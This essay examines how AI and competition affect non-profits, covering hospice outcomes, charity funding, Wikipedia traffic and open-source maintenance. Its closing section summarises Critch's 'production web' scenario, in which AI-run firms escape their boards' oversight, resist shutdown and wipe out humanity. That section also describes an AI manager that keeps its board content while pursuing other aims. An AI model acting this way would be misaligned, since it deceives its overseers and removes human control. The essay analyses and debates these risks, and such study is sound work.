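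Suppose a carpenter earns $100 a day and makes 10 chairs, so the labour in each chair costs $10. A concert takes four musicians a day and costs $400, or 40 chairs. New tools then let carpenters make 20 chairs a day, and their wages double. The labour in a chair still costs $10. The musicians would leave to make chairs unless their pay doubled too, so the concert now costs $800, or 80 chairs, even though the musicians are no less productive than before.

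Suppose a town has 90 carpenters and 10 musicians, and each carpenter becomes twice as productive. What happens to music's share of jobs and spending depends on what people want. If they want chairs and concerts in the same proportion as before, eight carpenters have to become musicians, and music's share of both jobs and spending rises from 10% to 18%, though people get about 82% more of both goods. If the town always spends a tenth of its income on concerts, music's share stays at 10%. If people are willing to replace concerts with recordings, the share falls.

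Between 2017 and 2025, the prices of non-profits' output rose by 36% and the volume rose by 13%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. For the whole economy, the figures were roughly 29% and 22%. Non-profits' faster price growth largely offset their slower output growth, so their share of spending hardly changed. They look like a mild case of a pattern that the economist William Nordhaus (2008) found across American industries, where those with slow productivity growth tended to have rising relative prices and slower growth in output.

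The slow productivity growth of non-profits is partly real and partly a result of how statisticians measure output, and nobody knows the proportions. Because many non-profits charge no market price, statisticians mostly add up their wages and the rental value of their buildings. If a hospice nurse learned to relieve pain twice as well for the same salary, measured output would not change.

Machines that replaced workers in other industries have therefore tended to increase labour-heavy non-profits' share of the economy, as long as someone paid the non-profits' rising costs. Funding kept up between 1970 and 2009 because Americans were getting richer and older, and Medicare and Medicaid, both created in 1965, paid hospitals more each year.

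The results were harsher when machines could perform the service itself. Sound films put thousands of American cinema musicians out of work within a few years of 1927, because one recording could accompany a film everywhere. Commercial live music shrank, but symphony orchestras survived by selling the live performance that a recording could not replace. Their costs kept rising, however, and they came to depend on gifts. In 1966 the Ford Foundation gave American orchestras about $80 million. AI may be able to do much more of the labour-heavy work itself, so non-profits may not gain from it as they did from earlier automation.

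### Did patients suffer when owners sought profit?

For-profit and non-profit providers treat different patients, so directly comparing their death rates is a poor way to judge their care. A nursing home that turns away the sickest patients can have a low death rate even if it treats the rest badly.

In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied nursing homes bought by private equity firms. These firms buy companies with investors' money and often a lot of debt, and usually aim to sell them within several years. The homes they bought took healthier patients than others did. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used distance, since people tend to choose a home near where they live, and which home is closest has little to do with how ill they are. They found that going to a home owned by private equity raised mortality by 11%. If 150 of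 every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, that means about 17 more deaths. The homes also had fewer nurses and complied less well with care standards.

Most of these homes had been for-profit before private equity bought them. The result is therefore strong evidence of how one kind of profit-seeking owner, with heavy debts and a short horizon, compares with others. It doesn't measure how many patients would have survived in a non-profit home. Gruber and colleagues note that another study reached a conflicting conclusion about whether private equity in nursing homes leaves people better or worse off.

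The evidence on hospices is more favourable to for-profit providers. Gruber and colleagues followed nearly 11 million Medicare patients with dementia for five years after diagnosis. They compared people from the same postcode area who were diagnosed before and after a for-profit hospice opened or closed nearby, so lasting differences between rich and poor areas could not distort the results. Being ten miles closer to a for-profit hospice raised the chance of using one by one percentage point.

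Medicare saved about $29,000 over the five years for each extra patient who entered a for-profit hospice. It spent $7,400 more on hospice care but far less on nursing facilities, hospital stays and drugs. Patients also had fewer operations and bedsores. However, these averages combine two very different groups of patients.

| | Otherwise no hospice care | Otherwise a non-profit hospice |
|---|---|---|
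| Share of the extra patients | 58% | 42% |
| Change in Medicare spending | −$44,000 | −$8,000 (could be zero) |
| Change in deaths within 90 days of diagnosis | +1.4 points (could be zero) | +7.7 points |
| Change in deaths within five years | +15.3 points | −0.7 points (could be zero) |

The left-hand column covers hospice care regardless of who owns the hospice. Patients who enter a hospice agree to give up treatment meant to prolong their lives, so some of them die sooner. On average they lost about seven months. Gruber and colleagues argue that this harms only those who didn't understand what they were agreeing to. If a year of life is worth $100,000, the savings outweigh the harm unless more than about 73% of patients were misinformed. This calculation favors the hospices because it counts the lost months as no harm to anybody who signed the form, and a person with dementia often has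 someone else sign it.

The right-hand column is the one that compares for-profits with non-profits. Gruber and colleagues find no evidence of major differences in quality, and by five years there is no difference in deaths. But the 90-day figure, though imprecise (its plausible range is 1 to 14 points), could mean real harm to patients who would otherwise have gone to a non-profit.

Families rate for-profit hospices lower, on average, than non-profit ones. RAND researchers analysed more than 650,000 surveys that relatives filled in after a patient's death, covering over 3,100 hospices between 2017 and 2019. After adjusting for patients' age and illness, they found that relatives of patients in for-profit hospices were nearly 5 percentage points less likely to say they would definitely recommend the hospice. For-profits did worse on all eight measures, including help with pain, and for-profit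 chains did worst. A later study cited by MedPAC found a similar gap in 2021 and 2022.

These surveys can't prove that ownership caused the gap, because families who choose a non-profit may differ in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The surveys may also understate the gap, because the smallest and newest hospices don't have to take part, and these include many of the providers that worry investigators. Some for-profits scored above the national average.

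The two sets of results are compatible. Medicare's bills record whether a patient had surgery, but not whether a nurse came promptly when the patient had a bad night. A daily payment gives a profit-seeking owner a reason to enrol people early and visit no more than necessary. Early enrolment happened to save Medicare money on dementia patients, because the alternatives were so expensive. So the profit motive expanded a useful service but somewhat reduced its quality, and the payment rule contributed as much to this outcome as the motive did.

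Hospitals allow a more direct test, because some have switched between non-profit and for-profit status. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar ones that did not. The converted hospitals' finances improved more, and the researchers found no effect on death rates. Insurers, regulators and doctors watch hospitals closely, and many non-profit hospitals already behaved much like businesses, so new owners may have had less to change.

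For-profit hospitals seem quicker to close. They made up 11% of rural American hospitals in 2013 but 36% of those that closed over the next five years, according to a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office. A for-profit was therefore about four and a half times as likely to close as other rural hospitals. The for-profits may have been in weaker areas, but an earlier study of all American hospitals between 1984 and 2000 also found that they were quicker both to open and to close.

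In 2003, Henry Hansmann, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that non-profit hospitals were slower than for-profit ones to reduce their capacity when demand fell. This persistence is very valuable to a town whose only emergency department loses money, but in a city with too many hospital beds it ties up money and nurses that patients elsewhere could use.

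## What automation does to non-profits

Most American non-profits now use AI. Heyman (2026), in *AI won’t save nonprofits*, cites a figure of 92% from Virtuous, a company that sells fundraising software to non-profits. That figure counts any use at all, and most of these organisations use AI ad hoc, without shared systems. Heyman also cites a 2025 survey by the AI Equity Project in which only about 15% of non-profits had a policy on responsible AI use.

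Far fewer non-profits build their services around AI. Fast Forward's *2026 AI for Humanity Report* (2026) surveyed 119 of them in 20 countries, with support from Google's charitable arm. The survey can show how committed users work, but not how common they are. Both Virtuous and Google stand to gain if non-profits use more AI.

Heavy use of AI could increase or reduce the room for non-profit activity. The table lists five channels through which AI affects non-profits. The last row covers freely shared knowledge, the area where several channels operate at once and where researchers have measured the most.

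| Change | Likely effect on non-profits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Services cost less to provide | More help per dollar, but stronger profit-seeking rivals | Theory and individual cases |
| Software replaces donated labour | Loss of a cost advantage | Theory |
| Quality becomes easier or harder to check | Decline if easier, growth if harder | Theory, and some evidence that checking has become harder |
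| Income moves from wages to capital | Perhaps more money, from fewer donors | Theory, and data from before generative AI |
| Non-profits come to depend on AI suppliers | Help now, weaker bargaining power later | Gifts already announced; the later effects are predictions |
| AI answers replace visits to shared knowledge | Fewer readers, then perhaps fewer contributors | Measured for readers, mostly predicted for contributors |

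### Cheaper services

Fine's *AI and Nonprofit Strategic Independence* describes how AI helped The Adventure Project, a small charity that works to create jobs in Africa. Its co-founder, Becky Straw, paid a developer $7,000 for a website seven years ago but could never afford to add a map of the charity's progress. In 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the code for the map, and Straw added it herself, although she knew no more about programming than before.

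Savings like this matter less in a hospice. If a nurse spends a quarter of her time on paperwork and the rest with patients, and AI halves the paperwork, she has a sixth more time for patients. That is a real gain, but somebody still has to wash and turn the patients, and much non-profit work is similarly hands-on.

Profit-seeking rivals can buy the same software, and lower costs may tempt founders to seek profit too. In the example based on Glaeser and Shleifer's model, quality q costs q²/2 to produce, and buyers can't see the quality. The founder ends up with 4 if she runs a non-profit and 2 if she seeks profit. Now suppose AI halves the cost of quality.

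| | Profit-seeking | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 4 | 5 |
| Price | 20 | 25 |
| Cost of production | 4 | 6.25 |
| Surplus | 16 | 18.75 |
| Value of the surplus to the founder | 16 | 9.4 |
| Guilt | 2 | 0 |
| What the founder ends up with | 14 | 9.4 |

The founder now prefers to seek profit, even though buyers are no better informed, because the surplus has grown and she would give up half its value by running a non-profit. In this example, a fall in costs of about 35% is enough to reverse her choice. Her customers get quality of 4, which only a non-profit would have supplied before, but a non-profit would now supply 5.

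In the example, the founder keeps the whole saving. If competition forced her to charge at least 9.25 less under either form, she would choose the non-profit again. Lower costs should therefore draw profit-seeking firms mainly into fields where prices stay high, such as those where a public insurer sets the fee.

Official statistics may not capture these changes well, because they measure much of non-profits' output by the wages paid. If a charity replaced half of a $1 million payroll with $100,000 of software and helped as many people, its measured output could fall by nearly half. So a falling non-profit share of output might partly mean that charities had become more efficient. The official count of non-profit jobs stops in 2022, too early to show any effect of generative AI.

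### When software does the donated work

Non-profits save money when staff accept lower pay to work for them, which is called labour donation. They lose that saving when software does the work, because software costs the same whoever buys it. Suppose a charity's caseworkers accept $50,000 a year, while a profit-seeking rival must pay $70,000 for the same work. Either can buy software that does one caseworker's job for $10,000, so the charity loses its $20,000 advantage on each job it automates.

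| | Charity's cost | Rival's cost | Charity's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | $500,000 | $700,000 | $200,000 |
| Software does six of the ten jobs | $260,000 | $340,000 | $80,000 |
| Software does all ten jobs | $100,000 | $100,000 | none |

Automation lets a charity help far more people for the same money, but it removes the charity's advantage in bidding for city contracts. The loss is larger where volunteers did the work, because software costs more than free labour.

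Committed workers also help keep an organisation to its mission. A caseworker who took a pay cut to help homeless people will probably object if her manager starts turning away the most difficult clients, whereas an obedient AI system would not.

Software rarely takes over a whole job at once. If it handles the forms, caseworkers have more time to visit people and win their trust, and donated labour still saves money on that work. AI can also multiply what volunteers achieve, as it has on Korean Wikipedia. The savings from donated labour should therefore shrink most in routine office work and least where clients want a person.

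### If buyers could see quality

AI could also weaken the original reason for trusting non-profits. Suppose the founder in Glaeser and Shleifer's model has the old production costs, but an AI system now measures quality exactly and courts accept its measurements. She can then write quality into the contract, and buyers pay 5q for whatever quality q she promises.

A profit-seeking founder chooses q to maximise

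5q − q²/2 − 2(5 − q),

which keeps rising until quality reaches the ideal of 5. She receives 25, spends 12.5 and keeps 12.5. A non-profit founder also supplies 5, but her surplus of 12.5 is worth only 6.25 to her.

| | Profit-seeking | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality when buyers can't see it | 2 | 4 |
| What the founder ends up with | 2 | 4 |
| Quality when buyers can see it | 5 | 5 |
| What the founder ends up with | 12.5 | 6.25 |

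So her preference reverses. She could spend up to 8.5 on the checks, about a third of the price, and still do better than by running a non-profit whose quality nobody could see. Buyers get the best quality under either form, so they would lose nothing if non-profits disappeared from this market.

AI will measure some kinds of quality much better than others. Sensors in a nursing home can record how quickly a nurse answers a call. They are worse at showing whether she was kind, and many residents would hate having a camera in the room. If families pay for fast responses, a profit-seeking owner may tell nurses to arrive quickly and leave quickly.

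AI makes quality harder to judge where people have relied on signs that software can now imitate. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, note that fluent AI text has made grammar, structure and apparent sourcing almost useless as signs of quality. Fast Forward offers charities an AI coach for writing grant applications and funders an AI tool for assessing them. A clear application is now much weaker evidence that somebody competent has thought about the project.

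False claims can also overwhelm the people who check them. The maintainer of curl, a free program for transferring data, said that 20% of the security reports he received in 2025 were AI-generated "slop". In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) cite this case and say that volunteers spent hours on flaws that didn't exist.

If a nursery can generate charming daily reports and dozens of fake reviews, parents once again can't judge its quality, and the founder does better by running it as a non-profit. This helps honest non-profits only if parents can confirm their non-profit status. A public register makes that fairly easy, though it won't show whether the managers take the mission seriously.

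AI is most likely to displace non-profits where someone independent can test the results. It may strengthen the case for non-profits where most of the evidence of results comes from the seller, as is common in care and overseas aid.

### Giving when fewer people earn wages

Even if people still want non-profits, somebody has to pay for them. Suppose a country's income is $100 billion, split equally between wages and capital. Workers give away 2% of their income and owners of capital give 3%. AI then doubles national income but cuts total wages to $20 billion.

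| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from wages | $1.0bn | $0.4bn |
| Gifts from capital income | $1.5bn | $5.4bn |
| Total gifts | $2.5bn | $5.8bn |
| Workers' share of gifts | 40% | 7% |

Charities have more than twice as much money, but workers have little say in how they spend it. That aggravates the problem Salamon described, in which wealthy donors decide what poor people need. A food bank that relies on many small gifts might close while a university receives more than it can use. If owners gave only 0.5% of their income, total gifts would barely change, although national income had doubled. (They would rise from $1.25 billion to $1.3 billion.)

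American giving was becoming more concentrated before generative AI. The share of households that gave to charity fell from about 66% in 2000 to just under 50% in 2018, according to Indiana University's Lilly Family School of Philanthropy. Total giving stayed close to 2% of GDP because the remaining donors gave more.

AI is already creating fortunes that could continue this trend. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company was valued at $965 billion in June 2026, according to *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* (Gamboa, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI. But a pledge can take decades to become grants, and its value depends on the share price in the meantime.

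People who lose their jobs to AI might have more time to volunteer, but past figures give little reason to expect a surge. In 2015, 27% of employed Americans volunteered for an organisation, compared with 23% of unemployed people and 21% of those outside the labour force, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The groups differ in age, health and education, so the gap doesn't prove that jobs encourage volunteering, but free time alone is clearly not enough. Colleagues often ask each other to volunteer, and people worried about the rent may not feel like it. Secure income without work could affect volunteering differently from unemployment, and retired people are probably a better guide to its effect.

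### Free staff and free software

AI companies now offer non-profits money, software and people. In June 2026 Anthropic committed an initial $150 million to train 1,000 people early in their careers and place them full-time in American non-profits for a year (*Introducing Claude Corps*, 2026). The fellows receive $85,000 each, and the first group was due to start in October (Constantin, *Anthropic is spending $150M to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits*, 2026). Gamboa reported that at least 400 of the host organisations also get $10,000 and free credits for using Claude. The fellows' pay totals $85 million, more than half the budget. Even so, the programme supplies only about one fellow for every 13,000 non-profit workers.

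Varela's *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence* reports that OpenAI's foundation also announced a $50 million commitment to non-profits in June. Varela writes that arguably no group needs free AI tools and expert staff more than non-profits, which face growing demand after funding cuts, but asks whether the deal is too good to be true. Anthropic justifies the programme by arguing that AI companies have a responsibility to spread the benefits of AI and invest in the workers whose jobs it disrupts.

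The main risk comes when the free credits run out. If a fellow has built a food bank's booking system on Claude, the food bank could find it as hard to switch suppliers as the law firm with three years of files in one AI assistant. A cautious food bank would ask the fellow for a system that works with several suppliers' models.

Charities may also lose some independence. A charity that campaigns on privacy or job losses might hesitate to criticise a company that pays one of the charity's staff. Charities have always faced this problem with large donors, but here the donor also supplies a tool that the charity uses every day.

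AI can also reduce non-profits' dependence on suppliers. Fine points out that they have relied on commercial software companies for decades. Straw's map should keep working if she never uses Claude again, because the charity has the code, though it still relies on Mapbox, a commercial map service. A charity becomes more independent when it uses AI to build something it then owns, but is tied to the supplier if it needs AI to run the service every day.

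Anthropic plans to evaluate the programme after its first year. The most useful test would be to check a year later which systems the hosts still use and what they pay for them.

### Wikipedia's missing readers

Wikipedia's volunteers write articles that anyone may read or copy for free. AI companies train their models on this work and use it to answer questions. But people who get their answers from AI may never visit Wikipedia, where they might have corrected a mistake or seen a request for donations.

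Wikipedia needs many readers for each donor or editor it gains. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, estimates in its draft plan for 2026–27 that Wikipedia has about 1.5 billion readers a month, 7.7 million donors and 273,000 editors. That is roughly one donor for every 195 readers and one editor for every 5,500.

*Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026), a paper commissioned by Wikipedia's Swiss association, reports that page views by people fell 8% in 2025 and an average of 11.7% in the first five months of 2026. The 12.4 billion views in May 2026 were the fewest in any month since current records began in 2015.

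Bots made more than 88 billion page views on Wikipedia in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that bots account for 35% of traffic but 65% of the traffic that costs most to serve, because they often request obscure pages that Wikipedia's servers don't keep ready. These requests raise Wikipedia's costs without bringing in donations.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI caused part of the decline. In May 2024 Google began showing AI summaries above its ordinary search results to everyone in the United States, but not in Germany or France until at least 2025. The paper compares how many visits search engines sent to each version of about half a million articles that existed in both English and German, and a similar number in English and French.

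| Average monthly search visits per article | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, matched with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, matched with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

English articles kept 84.3% of their visits and German ones kept 89.2%, so English traffic fell by about 5.5% relative to German. It fell by 4.8% relative to French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

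About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole loss came from American readers, they made 12–14% fewer search visits. The true figure is probably lower, because Google brought the summaries to other countries during 2024. The German and French figures also fell by more than a tenth, which Google's summaries can't explain. Some of that drop may be seasonal, since the two periods cover different months.

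*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes this way of measuring visits. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper run by Wikipedia's editors, published a different objection. It reported a 23% fall in visits between 2022 and 2025, but the article's author doubted that AI summaries were the main cause and suspected a deeper generational change. Many young people now look for information in videos. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's estimate leaves plenty of room for that explanation, though it misses people who ask a chatbot without ever using a search engine.

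The fall in Wikipedia's readership has not yet clearly reduced the number of editors. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, studied editing on English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025. They found some short-term changes after ChatGPT's release but little evidence that it altered the longer trends. One of those trends was already worrying, because a shrinking core of editors was doing a growing share of the work of settling disputes and setting rules. Their data stop before the steepest fall in readers, and a loss of readers may take years to reduce the number of editors.

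AI has greatly increased what some volunteers can do. A Korean Wikipedia editor built WikiVault, an AI tool that mostly helps translate articles from English. Song and colleagues found that only 55 editors used it in its first ten months, but they produced 11.1% of new articles and 27% of all added text with its help. These articles were longer than others and attracted a good number of readers.

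New text then began to arrive faster than the other editors could review it, so they organised extra reviewing and eventually limited the tool's use. Translations also carried over English editors' decisions about what mattered. English Wikipedia was stricter and decided in March 2026 to block AI-generated text. The Korean limits seem a better model for smaller editions, which lack many articles that larger ones have, as long as enough experienced volunteers remain to check the text.

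### Open-source software that nobody visits

Programmers also share open-source software, which is code that anyone can use and change. With "vibe coding", a user describes a program and an AI agent builds it, often from open-source packages that the user never hears about. Koren and colleagues study how this affects the people who maintain those packages. Many maintainers benefit when users visit a project's website, because visitors may buy a related product, offer them a job or give them recognition.

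In Koren and colleagues' model, a developer first pays to write a package and then finds out how good it is. She shares it only if the users it attracts will bring her enough reward to cover the cost of publishing and maintaining it. The number of shared packages turns out to be

M = π/(τk),

where π is the reward per user, τ is the cost of sharing and k depends on how much packages vary in quality. If a share v of users go through AI and bring no reward, π falls to (1 − v) times its old value, and so does M.

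AI also makes each package more useful, by a factor of (1 − v)^(−1/θ), where v is the share of use that goes through AI and θ measures how readily people switch between using a package directly and using it through AI. With θ = 3 and v = 70%, packages become 49% more useful and new software costs about 12% less to develop. The table shows the model's results, using Koren and colleagues' preferred values for the other parameters.

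| | Only developers use AI | Users do too, and bring no reward |
|---|---|---|
| Packages started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | no change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Value to users | +5% | −36% |

AI can help open-source software or ruin it, depending on whether maintainers still benefit when people use their work. For as many developers to write packages as before, each person who uses a package through AI would have to bring maintainers at least 84% as much reward as a direct visitor, or 84% of maintainers' income would have to come from sources that don't depend on visits.

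The loss to users depends on people switching to AI more readily than they switch between packages. If the opposite were true, users would gain even with fewer packages. Koren and colleagues took their figure for switching between packages from a study of video games, which is weak support. They expect packages to be harder to swap than games, which would make the loss larger. The model also assumes that new software needs people to design it. If an AI agent can write a small package from scratch, users lose little when the shared version disappears. They would lose much more if a large package disappeared, such as a database that thousands of companies have tested.

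Tailwind, a popular free toolkit for designing websites, fits the prediction closely. Its creator, Adam Wathan, said in January 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people than ever were using it. Tailwind belongs to a company that gives the toolkit away and sells extras, which people learned about by visiting the documentation. After Wathan described the problem, Google and other technology companies began to sponsor the project.

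Stack Overflow, a commercial site where programmers answer each other's questions for free, has also shrunk. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that its activity, in contributions as well as visits, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT. But a chatbot could probably answer many of the missing questions, so the loss to public knowledge may be smaller than 25%.

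There is good evidence that AI helps people write software. Koren and colleagues cite field experiments in which it raised programmers' productivity by 26–56%, and a study of 170,000 developers in which adopters contributed 3.6% more code per quarter. AI can also help the maintainers it burdens. The maintainer of curl had complained about invented flaws, but later in 2025 praised a researcher whose AI tools had found dozens of real bugs.

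These gains show that contributing has become easier, but Koren and colleagues worry about whether people will still have a reason to do it. However, much open-source work doesn't depend on visits. According to a 2024 survey they cite, companies and other organisations contribute about $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly by letting their employees work on it. A company that needs a database to keep working will pay someone to fix it whether or not anybody reads the documentation. The danger is greatest for small projects that many people use but nobody feels responsible for.

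Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies pay the maintainers of software packages according to how often the companies' agents use each package, much as Spotify pays musicians. The companies already track usage closely enough to do this. Wikipedia has a voluntary version called Wikimedia Enterprise, which has sold heavy users a reliable feed of its articles since 2021. Google was its first customer. Such payments can make up for lost donations, but not for the loss of readers who would have noticed a mistake and become editors.

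## Whether competition leaves room for activity that does not pay

Slack, the time and money that competition leaves free, lets a programmer maintain free software on Sundays and a hospital treat people who cannot pay. Several writers expect strong competition to use up nearly all of this slack, because anyone who spends resources on something other than growth grows more slowly than someone who doesn't. Given enough time, the fastest growers own almost everything, and activities they don't pay for disappear. AI could speed this up because AI systems can work without days off.

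### Three reasons to expect slack to disappear

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes traps in which competitors give up something they value to get ahead, until all of them have given it up and nobody is ahead. In one example, 1,000 fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so nobody makes a profit. Filters solve the problem for $300 a month per farm, leaving each farmer with $700. Then one farmer switches his filter off and earns $999, while the others earn $699. The others therefore switch theirs off too, and soon everyone earns nothing again.

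Alexander thought spare resources, physical limits and coordination had limited such traps, and he expected technology to weaken all three. For example, an employer can't make a worker go without sleep for long, but can replace her with a machine.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that the outlook would change if they were only 95% selfish. That would not be enough in his lake example. A farmer who cared about his neighbours' money 5% as much as his own would still turn off his filter, because he would gain $299 and count their total loss of $999 as about $50. He would have to care roughly 30% as much to leave it on. But even a completely selfish farmer would vote for a rule that made everyone use a filter, because he would earn $700 with the rule and nothing without it.

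Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, was more concerned with which kinds of minds would win. He imagined people who exist as software and can buy any mental skill they need, such as arithmetic or planning. Those who kept doing their own thinking would lose out to more efficient rivals. The result might be a rich, sophisticated economy with nobody conscious in it. In his other scenario, the workers are conscious but never stop working, because play, art and friendship no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom argued that nobody has good grounds for ruling out either outcome, though he predicted neither.

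In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson predicts that most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence unless a strong central power prevents it. People have become richer only because the economy has grown faster than the population. If income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000, but our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Growth must therefore slow, while groups that want large families, such as the Hutterites, keep multiplying. Hanson thinks people evolved to spend more on things like charity and leisure in good times, partly to win allies, and that the present is one very long good time.

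Hanson expects these descendants to be "basically happy", so he does not think the end of slack would be a disaster. In *Dreamtime Drift* (2024) he added that he had not thought enough about how hard and painful the return to stronger selection might be.

These arguments call for different remedies. The fish farmers all end up worse off by their own standards, so all of them would gain from an agreement. Hanson's large families are getting what they want, so they don't have that reason to sign one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Video and transcript of talk on Can goodness compete* (2025), and thinks Alexander's essay blurs it. Coordination can end a race that every competitor dislikes, but not competition from what Carlsmith calls "locusts", which value growth and consuming resources for their own sake.

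### Two funds over a hundred years

Suppose two funds start with $100 million each and earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a fraction s of its assets on its mission each year. If r is the return, the second fund's share of their combined wealth after t years is

(1 + r − s)ᵗ / [(1 + r)ᵗ + (1 + r − s)ᵗ].

The table shows where different rates of spending leave the second fund after a century.

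| Spent on the mission each year | Fund's size after 100 years | Share of the two funds' total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $13.2bn | 50% |
| 0.25% of assets | $10.4bn | 44% |
| 1% of assets | $5.1bn | 28% |
| 3% of assets | $724m | 5% |
| 5% of assets | $100m | under 1% |

The fund that spends 3% has grown about sevenfold. It spent $3 million on its mission in the first year, can now spend nearly $22 million a year, and has spent $937 million in total. Yet its share has fallen from half to about a twentieth. A fund that spends its full 5% return does not grow.

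Bostrom distinguishes these two ways of being outcompeted, in which a group either dies out or survives with an ever smaller share. He considers even the second a disaster, because the groups that grow use up resources that could have served better purposes. That judgment seems too strong for a charity that runs hospices. If its budget grows sevenfold and its cost per patient stays the same, it can care for seven times as many people, however much the other fund owns.

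But the charity's costs may rise. The two funds' combined wealth has grown 69-fold, and if the price of land rose as much, the charity could afford only about a tenth as much land as when it started. A falling share of wealth is therefore most harmful where charities need things in fixed supply, or where the richest bidder can buy political influence.

The comparison is also harsh on non-profits because few owners reinvest everything for a century. If the first fund's owners took out 3% a year to spend on themselves, the two funds would grow equally fast. A non-profit would then be spending on its mission what its rival pays its owners. A firm that pays its owners nothing is a greater threat to non-profits, and an AI-run firm could do this if its owners lost control of it or were content to let it grow.

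### Saving now and giving later

Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, who have both written about the long-run effects of AI, object that people who want to do good can reinvest everything too. Shulman imagined two civilisations racing to settle the universe. One wants to fill it with happy lives, and the other only wants to expand. The first can expand almost as fast if it waits to create happy lives until there is little left to claim. Until then, its probes only have to carry some extra instructions. Shulman suggested that this might slow them by a trillionth, which would put them a hundredth of a light year behind after a journey of ten billion light years. Hanson replied that the plan could work but would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

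Christiano concluded that competition selects for patience. Someone who wants to help strangers in a thousand years has as much reason to build up wealth as someone who wants to own everything, and more reason than someone who wants luxuries now. He argued that patient altruists have not already taken over because animals, including people, rarely plan that far ahead and can't reliably pass on their values. A foundation has to keep hiring new staff, so over the generations its aims drift towards those of the people available. AI might remove that obstacle. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that AI systems need not age or die, and that people might be able to reset a system whose goals had drifted.

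A few people have tried something like this. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen at 5%. He had calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 in a century. Neither fund grew that much, but together they held about $7 million in 1990, after the cities had spent part of the money. Warren Buffett reinvested nearly all his wealth for decades before he began giving away billions of dollars a year in 2006.

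Most foundations could not copy them. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which puts a fund earning 5% in the bottom row of the table. Waiting also hurts the people a charity exists to help, since a food bank that invested its income for a century would leave many people hungry in the meantime. Shulman and Christiano's argument therefore gives good reason to think that altruists could keep their wealth, but much weaker reason to expect much non-profit activity while the competition lasts. If every altruist saved as aggressively as the most ruthless competitor, charities might close for lack of donations even as their supporters grew richer.

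### Critch's production web

Shulman and Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI companies in an exchange with the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch imagined software that learns to manage companies. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as mining, construction and electricity, trade mainly with each other because people are too slow. Eventually this "production web" can run without outside help. It sells people cheap goods for a while, so regulators can't easily show any harm. By the time people realise that the firms' aims don't include human survival, the factories are too well defended to shut down. The firms use up the farmland, water and oxygen, and people die out.

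Critch told the story several ways. In one version software replaces managers first, in another it replaces engineers first, and the ending is the same. He wanted to show that fixing a single company or AI system might not help, because competitive pressure would lead another to take its place. (Alexander's imaginary battery company follows a similar path.)

Christiano asked why the shareholders would do so badly if each firm's AI was working for them. A firm that served its owners could automate just as fast, make the same deals and still hand over the proceeds. If food ran short, it would put as much effort into getting food as into getting electricity. Critch answered that the boards would stop checking on their AI managers, because firms that paused for meetings would lose to firms that didn't. Every board would want the others to slow down, but they would fail to agree on it. Christiano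 thought that an AI manager that kept its board content while drifting from what the board wanted was simply misaligned, and that the obvious remedy was to make AI do what its owners want.

They also disagreed about how much it costs a firm to serve human values. Christiano thought it cost very little. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income when the average is 99% would see their share of the world fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the loss is smaller, about a third.

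His case is stronger if looking after people costs a limited sum instead of a fixed percentage of wealth. Suppose AI raises returns to 30% a year, and two groups of countries own $100 trillion each. One reinvests everything. The other spends $5 trillion on its people in the first year and 10% more each year after that. Its share of the total falls at first but settles at about 43%, because its wealth grows much faster than its spending. If returns were only 5%, even a constant $5 trillion a year would use up everything it earned, and its share would shrink towards zero. Faster growth therefore makes it easier to afford looking after people, provided that the group doing so gets the same returns as everyone else.

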